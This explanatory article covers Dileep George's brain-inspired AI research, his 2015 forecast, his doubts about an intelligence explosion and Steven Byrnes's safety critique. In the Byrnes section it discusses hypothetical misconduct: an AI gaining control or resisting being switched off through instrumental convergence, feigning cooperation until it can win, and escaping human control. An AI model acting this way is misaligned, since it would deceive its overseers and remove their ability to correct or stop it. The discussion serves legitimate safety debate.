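At DeepMind, George and his colleagues also applied these ideas to transformers, the neural networks behind large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. LLMs can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt without further training, an ability called in-context learning. *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (2023), which George co-wrote, offers an explanation of this ability based on CSCGs.

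The idea is similar to the experiment with the familiar layout. A CSCG trained on sequences learns templates, or schemas, for patterns such as reversing a list. Given a prompt with new words, it finds a template that fits and attaches the words to the template's slots, leaving the transitions unchanged. Researchers can inspect the graph to see how the model does this. This makes the mechanism a useful hypothesis about how LLMs learn in context, but it does not prove that transformers learn the same way.

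*Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues, 2024) builds a cognitive map into a transformer. George was fourth of the five authors, all at Google DeepMind. The network must compress its history of observations and actions into a small set of discrete codes before it predicts the next observation. After training, the researchers extract a map from the codes, and an ordinary route-finding program searches it.

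The network predicted nearly as well as a standard transformer and solved shortest-path problems exponentially faster, because a program with a map can search places instead of routes. A model that can only predict has to try out possible routes, and with four moves to choose from at each step, there are 1,024 routes of five steps and over a million of ten. The network also made near-perfect predictions in new environments without retraining, and its maps of them were accurate enough for planning.

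The result partly supports George's larger programme, since an explicit map clearly helped with planning, as he would expect. But a transformer could learn the map after a fairly small change to its design, which weakens the case for replacing transformers altogether.

### Limits, and an attempt to learn from images

CSCG's designers have to give it a finished list of distinct observations and decide how many clones each one gets. Its map is static, so it has no natural way to represent a person who walks by or a chair that moves. Expectation maximisation is also hard to combine with neural networks, which learn by gradient descent, adjusting every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

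Other researchers have worked on these limits. In *Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* (2024), De Tinguy and colleagues built an agent whose map grows as it explores, and compared it with CSCG in environments of 7 to 23 rooms. But their agent learns by counting, so it is just as hard to connect to a neural network for vision as CSCG is.

In *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs* (July 2026), Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues rewrote CSCG so that gradient descent can train it. They joined it to a network that turns each image into one of a few symbols. Each location in their grid worlds had a digit, and every visit showed a different handwritten example of it. The system therefore had to learn that different images could show the same digit and that the same digit could mark different locations.

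It found every real connection in all four worlds, but it also learned many weak connections that did not exist. Nikzad and colleagues removed these by keeping only the links that the agent's reconstructed path used in more than 0.2% of its steps. The share of links that were real then rose sharply:

| World | Locations | Real links, before filtering | Real links, after filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
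| Small room, four digits | 16 | 44% | 100% |
| Corridors | 19 | 24% | 95% |
| Room with uniform middle | 36 | 27% | 95% |
| Two overlapping rooms | 87 | 16% | 100% |

The filter is reasonable because real links are crossed hundreds of times and false ones only a few times, and other cut-offs near 0.2% gave similar results. Training the two halves together was harder. Without careful balancing, the pressure to predict the sequence overwhelmed the vision network, which then gave every image the same symbol.

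This removes one obstacle, because the list of symbols no longer has to be supplied from outside. But the tests used handwritten digits, which are among the easiest images in machine learning, and the largest world had 87 locations. The researchers still set the number of clones by hand and had not tried three-dimensional scenes or changing surroundings. They see CSCG as one component of a larger system in which other networks would track anything that moves.

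### The move to Astera

On 25 February 2026 the Astera Institute announced that George would lead its AGI research. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who had worked with him since Vicarious and co-wrote most of the papers above, left Google DeepMind with him and became research lead. Lázaro-Gredilla will work on world models, internal models that let a system predict the results of its actions. McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, promised over $1 billion for the work over the next decade.

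Jed McCaleb, Astera's co-founder and chief executive, gives his reasons in the announcement. He expects transformers trained on huge datasets to keep improving, but thinks so much of the field works on them that good alternatives go unexplored. He points out that the brain needs far fewer examples and keeps learning throughout life. He also thinks systems built on the brain's principles could be more naturally aligned with how people think.

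The case for variety is sound even if brain-inspired AI is unlikely to succeed, because companies have little reason to fund research that will probably fail. The argument about alignment is much weaker, because a machine could learn as people do and still pursue goals they would object to, and McCaleb gives no evidence that brain-like learning produces human values.

George took over Obelisk, an AGI programme that Astera had run since 2020. In December 2025 Astera hired the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, known for her work on how the brain recognises faces and objects, to start a programme on the brain. It committed more than $600 million to her programme over a decade (Astera, 2025). It is unclear whether the later figure of $1 billion includes this money.

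Tsao's working hypothesis is that the brain builds its picture of the world by combining basic units according to rules, somewhat like words in a sentence. Her team plans to record from large numbers of neurons and then write patterns of activity into the brain to see whether the expected perception follows. George now works alongside these experimenters, which could matter a good deal for him, though they have their own hypothesis to test. His 2009 model of the cortex made predictions about particular cells that he could not test for lack of data, and his account of the hippocampus relied mainly on other people's published experiments.

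The questions in Astera's *Neuro-AI* overlap with the gaps in CSCG. They include how an agent can keep adapting to a changing environment, how it can tell which of its actions led to a rare reward, and how higher-level planning arises. Another is how to learn world models with several levels of hidden causes, which returns to the hierarchy in George's work at Numenta. The team measures its progress on tasks where people still do much better than the best AI.

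By early December 2026, news outlets seem not to have reported any results from George's group. Nine months is a short time to build a team, and Astera doesn't pressure its researchers to publish, so the lack of news is weak evidence of how the work is going. Outsiders can judge the programme only by the earlier papers, at least until Astera acts on McCaleb's commitment to open science.

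## His public views on language models, AGI and risk

George has argued for more than a decade that mainstream AI leaves out something important about how the brain learns. He made this case in January 2015 at a Puerto Rico conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. In his slides, *Working towards human-level intelligence*, he defined intelligence as the ability to model the world and act on it.

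### Old brain and new brain

An animal can also act without modelling the world, and George called the parts of the brain that work this way the "old brain". It served the dinosaurs well. Although some had brains the size of a walnut, dinosaurs lasted hundreds of times longer than *Homo sapiens* has so far.

Old-brain learning connects a stimulus to a desired response. It needs very many examples and works much like a look-up table, with little ability to imagine or plan. George put many modern methods in this group, including reinforcement learning and back-propagation, which calculates how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error. The "new brain", the neocortex, builds a model and can use it to imagine what has not happened yet.

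He also proposed a reason why the cortex learns quickly. A plain neural network has few built-in assumptions about its data, so it can learn almost anything but needs many examples, while a program designed for one task has many assumptions and can do little else. George placed the cortex in a "magic middle", where the same assumptions suit vision, hearing and touch but are specific enough to make learning efficient. As a result, people are bad at things that don't fit those assumptions, such as reading QR codes.

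The distinction between old and new methods is less clear than this suggests. Back-propagation can train both world models and systems that only react to inputs, and George's group at DeepMind later extracted usable maps from a transformer. In 2015 he also complained that many methods of the time were not generative, but today's LLMs generate new text. His complaint about how many training examples those methods needed has held up better.

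### The forecast of 2015

George estimated how likely the field was to solve "the fundamental research problems" within a given number of years. Counted from January 2015, his answers give these dates:

| Years after the talk | Dates | George's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 5 | By January 2020 | "No way" |
| 5 to 10 | 2020 to 2025 | Small possibility |
| 10 to 20 | 2025 to 2035 | Over 50% |

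In March 2026 George still thought that "there are core research problems to be solved", as he told Forbes for *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026). By his own judgement, the first two periods went as he had forecast. This is weak evidence of skill, because anyone pessimistic about AI in 2015 would have done equally well. The last period has eight years left and is the only one to which he gave more than a small chance. Even in 2035 the forecast may be hard to score, because he listed research questions, such as scene understanding and concept learning, but not what would count as solving them.

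### Why he doubted an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, an AI improves its own design, the better version improves it again, and its abilities soon leave people far behind. George expected "self-limiting forces" to prevent this. The main one was a shortage of data. He argued that going over the same data again and again adds no information, and cited a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let X be a fact about the world, Y the data an AI has about it, and Z anything the AI computes from Y alone. Then:

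I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No computation on the data can produce a result that contains more information about the world than the data did.

George asked his audience to imagine a superhuman AI built before anyone knew how gravity worked or that the Earth moved around the sun, and asked how long it would take to discover that one orbit lasts 365 days. His point was that the world limits how fast such data arrive. His slides also list an "intervention limit" without explaining it. Presumably he meant that many facts can be learned only through experiments, which take time however quickly the experimenter thinks.

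This is a good argument about facts that somebody has to observe, but the example is weaker than it looks. The sun moves almost one degree a day against the stars. An AI that watched for a month and assumed steady motion around a full circle would estimate the length of the year to within about 4%. It would need to wait longer only to confirm that the cycle repeats. A system with a better model needs less data. George has spent his career trying to build such systems, and the more he succeeds, the less a shortage of data will limit them.

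The argument is much weaker for mathematics and programming. The inequality measures information but not the work of extracting it. For example, the number 8,051 determines its two prime factors, but finding 83 and 97 still takes calculation. A theorem may follow from axioms that everyone knows and still take centuries to prove. An AI can check its own attempts at such problems by computation and learn from the ones that work. Go programs became stronger than any human player partly by playing against themselves.

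AI research consists largely of code and mathematics, so this is a serious gap in an argument about self-improvement. Researchers also have to run experiments on new models, which takes time and chips, so limits of the kind George described could slow an intelligence explosion. But he gave no reason to think these limits would stop it before the AI became dangerous.

### Airships and aeroplanes

In the same talk, George compared AI research to early work on flight and said that major breakthroughs would need some "wind-tunnel style research". He extended the comparison in a 2023 essay, *Welcome to the exciting dirigibles era of AI*. Engineers could improve dirigibles, or steerable airships, by making them larger and adding power, with little regard for how birds fly. In George's analogy, OpenAI and its competitors are the successful Zeppelin companies of the early 1900s, while he and like-minded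 researchers are the Wright brothers, working on a machine that performs far worse for now but will eventually overtake the airship.

If the analogy holds, LLMs will be useful and profitable for some time, and then reach a limit that greater size can't overcome. Impressive LLMs don't refute it, since airships did carry passengers across oceans. This also makes it hard to test. An airship's limit follows from physics. A cubic metre of hydrogen lifts only about a kilogram, so a useful airship has to be enormous, and an enormous hull is slow. Nobody has found a comparable law for LLMs, so the case for a limit has to rest on what they still do badly.

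There is strong evidence of continued progress. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR reported that this length had been doubling about every seven months and had reached about an hour by March 2025. The tasks were mostly in software, where a computer can check many of the answers, so these results don't show equal progress in every field.

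A result on ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what George meant by new-brain intelligence. The test puts an AI in unfamiliar environments without instructions, where it must work out the goal, model how things behave and plan its actions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang and OpenAI* (2026). Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had both suggested that AGI had arrived, without defining it. The scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that such systems only look up responses, though they don't settle whether AGI has arrived. The gap between the two scores also suggests that some of a model's apparent limits come from the software around it.

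The amount of experience that neural networks need supports George's view. Waymo's driving model has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, equivalent to hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, yet it can still drive in circles for no apparent reason, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Like chatbots, Waymo's model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of data.

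So far, these findings are consistent with LLMs, the airships in the analogy, still improving. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that earlier new paradigms proved useful once scaling the old one stopped producing results efficiently, and that scaling LLMs still seems to do so. George may be right that something better exists, but no brain-inspired system has yet overtaken LLMs in general use. The analogy also leaves out the possibility that a clumsy but capable LLM, unlike an airship, could help invent its own replacement.

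### "A tool, not a successor"

George discussed the longer-term future in May 2024 with the podcaster Daniel Faggella, whose series is about what should come after humanity. The episode's title, *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor*, sums up his view. George said that he was building AI "for the service of humanity". He added that people could build it in a way that made humans obsolete, but said, "I don't see the reason to, and I don't want to."

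George expected AI to develop gradually, so that society would notice problems as they appeared and adapt. This claim is more modest than his 2015 argument. It assumes that there will be enough time between the first warning and the worst harm, and that people will use that time well, but it doesn't require a law that limits intelligence.

### Steven Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, wrote a long response addressed to George. He is an unusual critic because he shares most of George's technical expectations. Like George, he thinks LLMs are probably the wrong kind of algorithm for powerful AGI, and he accepts the idea of a single general learning algorithm in the cortex. Both were unenthusiastic about government regulation of large training runs.

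George and Byrnes disagree about the order of the research. Byrnes argues that scientists should learn how to give such an AI safe motives before they work out the algorithm that makes it powerful. He would be happy for George to return to studying the cortex afterwards.

Byrnes could not recall George ever discussing an AGI's motives, but guessed that George might leave them out altogether. Hawkins has come close to this position, comparing intelligence to a map, which has no goals of its own. Byrnes replies that people will want AGI to invent new sciences and build factories, which takes planning and a lot of trial and error. A system will do that only if it is trying to achieve something. Learning also depends on motivation, since people become good at mathematics partly because they want to keep thinking about it.

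George might instead expect good motives to develop naturally in an intelligent system. Byrnes offers MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan, as a counter-example. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start being kind to the other characters. In rodents, small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a structure outside the cortex, are central to both aggression and caring for young. Byrnes expects the same of people, so he thinks it is a mistake to attribute human kindness to the new brain and cruelty to the old brain.

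He also thinks an AI could be dangerous even if no one gave it a dangerous goal. Even an AI that was only curious might reason that people could fail to give it enough interesting things to do, and try to gain control of its situation to prevent that. This is an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence, in which many different goals make the same means useful, such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off.

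Byrnes argues that an AI could become competent without good motives, and points to high-functioning sociopaths as proof that someone can be capable without caring about others. He adds that companies could profit from an AI that cared nothing for people, as slave owners profited from the work of people who were waiting for a chance to revolt. If George has a method for giving AI good motives, Byrnes would like to see it in pseudocode, an outline of a program precise enough for others to examine.

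Byrnes's most direct challenge to George's research concerns where motives come from. He thinks that the innate drives behind hunger, pain and friendship come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem. If so, studying the cortex would show how to build a powerful world model but not how to make a system that has one care about anyone. The objection is serious, but Byrnes probably goes too far when he says that such work will "basically not help". A drive to treat people well has to connect to whatever the system has learned about people. Researchers could design and check that connection more easily if they could read the learned model, as they can with George's clone graphs.

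### Would there be time to adapt?

Byrnes then questions George's hope that society would deal with problems as they came up. He points out that people have known about the dangers of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change for decades without removing them. Even agreement is not always enough, he argues, since the Soviet Union ratified a treaty against biological weapons in the 1970s but secretly continued its huge biological weapons programme.

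Byrnes tests the idea of AI as a tool by asking whether AGIs will eventually found and run almost all companies. He argues that even if many owners might prefer to stay in charge and use AI as an adviser, one person could let AGIs start thousands of businesses at once and become immensely rich. A company whose staff insisted on understanding every decision would move more slowly and lose to a competitor with less oversight. Owners could easily get around a law against AI-run companies by having a person sign the papers. If Byrnes is right, AI could stop being a tool in George's sense without anyone choosing a successor to humanity.

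George stressed in the interview that AGI would not develop infinitely fast. Byrnes replies that it could still develop too fast. He thinks the period that matters runs from when a new algorithm causes problems that everybody can see to when it can permanently escape human control. He guesses that this period might last a couple of years, or might not exist at all, because hardly anyone pays attention to an algorithm while it performs worse than LLMs. Byrnes gives George's own work as an example.

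Once such an algorithm worked, developers could run it on the chips, software and data centres that already exist for LLMs. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that most of the five years between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which would not have to happen again. Byrnes adds that George's algorithms are meant to learn from much less data, so they may also need much less computing power. Byrnes guesses that a human-level system could run on a gaming graphics card, which would make it very hard to police.

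Byrnes also doubts that early accidents would give a reliable warning, because a competent AI with bad motives could cooperate until it expected to win, much as people planning a coup usually wait. In his view, even if people saw the problem and made an honest effort to solve it, they might take too long, as the history of cancer research shows.

Byrnes's timescales are guesses, and he admits that the AGI algorithms could be decades away. George's clone model has progressed slowly, with five years between the 2021 paper and the version that learned from handwritten digits. This fits Byrnes's account as well as George's, since Byrnes expects a long, obscure period of development before anything dramatic happens. His argument requires only a real chance of a short period, because an escape could be irreversible.

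Byrnes doesn't question George's intentions, and notes that George signed the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines from a 2017 Future of Life Institute conference. One of them advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI capabilities. That is in tension with George's 2015 argument, but signing a list of 23 principles is only weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

### What he has said since

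George seems not to have answered Byrnes directly in public. His later comments deal more with what LLMs are than with what might motivate their successors. In March 2025 he teased neuroscientists on Bluesky by asking how they knew that the brain was not a large transformer. When one suggested that other models would do as well if they could be scaled to the same size, George asked him to pick one and offered to raise the money. He insisted that building suitable hardware was purely an engineering problem. If so, what is lacking is good algorithms, which is consistent with his own choice of work.

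He also enjoys using the technology. That October he had an AI write the code for a website for his comics about AGI. He found that the process felt "magical" at times, if one was willing to settle for "good enough".

At a Simons Institute workshop on language models, George said that LLMs "understand in a way that's very different from how humans understand". He described language as "a mechanism to control other people's mental simulations", a remark he later reposted. On this view, a sentence is like a set of instructions for a listener who already has a world model. An LLM learns mostly from the instructions, so it may use them well and still lack much of what they refer to.

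Sometime between November 2025 and February 2026, he published a blog post on the risks of *not* building AGI. Its title begins "If no one", apparently in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Those risks are a fair argument against people who would ban AGI, but not against Byrnes, who wants AGI to exist eventually and asks only that work on its motives come first.

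In March 2026, after moving to Astera, George hoped research on the brain would lead to AI that was more efficient, transparent and controllable, according to *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint*. He and McCaleb both doubted that scaling transformers would produce AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AGI to take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" rather than a single sweeping one. Altman also thinks new ideas are necessary, so his view is closer to theirs than the airship analogy suggests.

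Transparency and control would help with the problem Byrnes describes, but they are still hopes. In the same article, McCaleb listed motivation, planning and decision-making among the things transformers lack. If Astera intends to build AI with motivation, George's group will have to decide what goals it should have.
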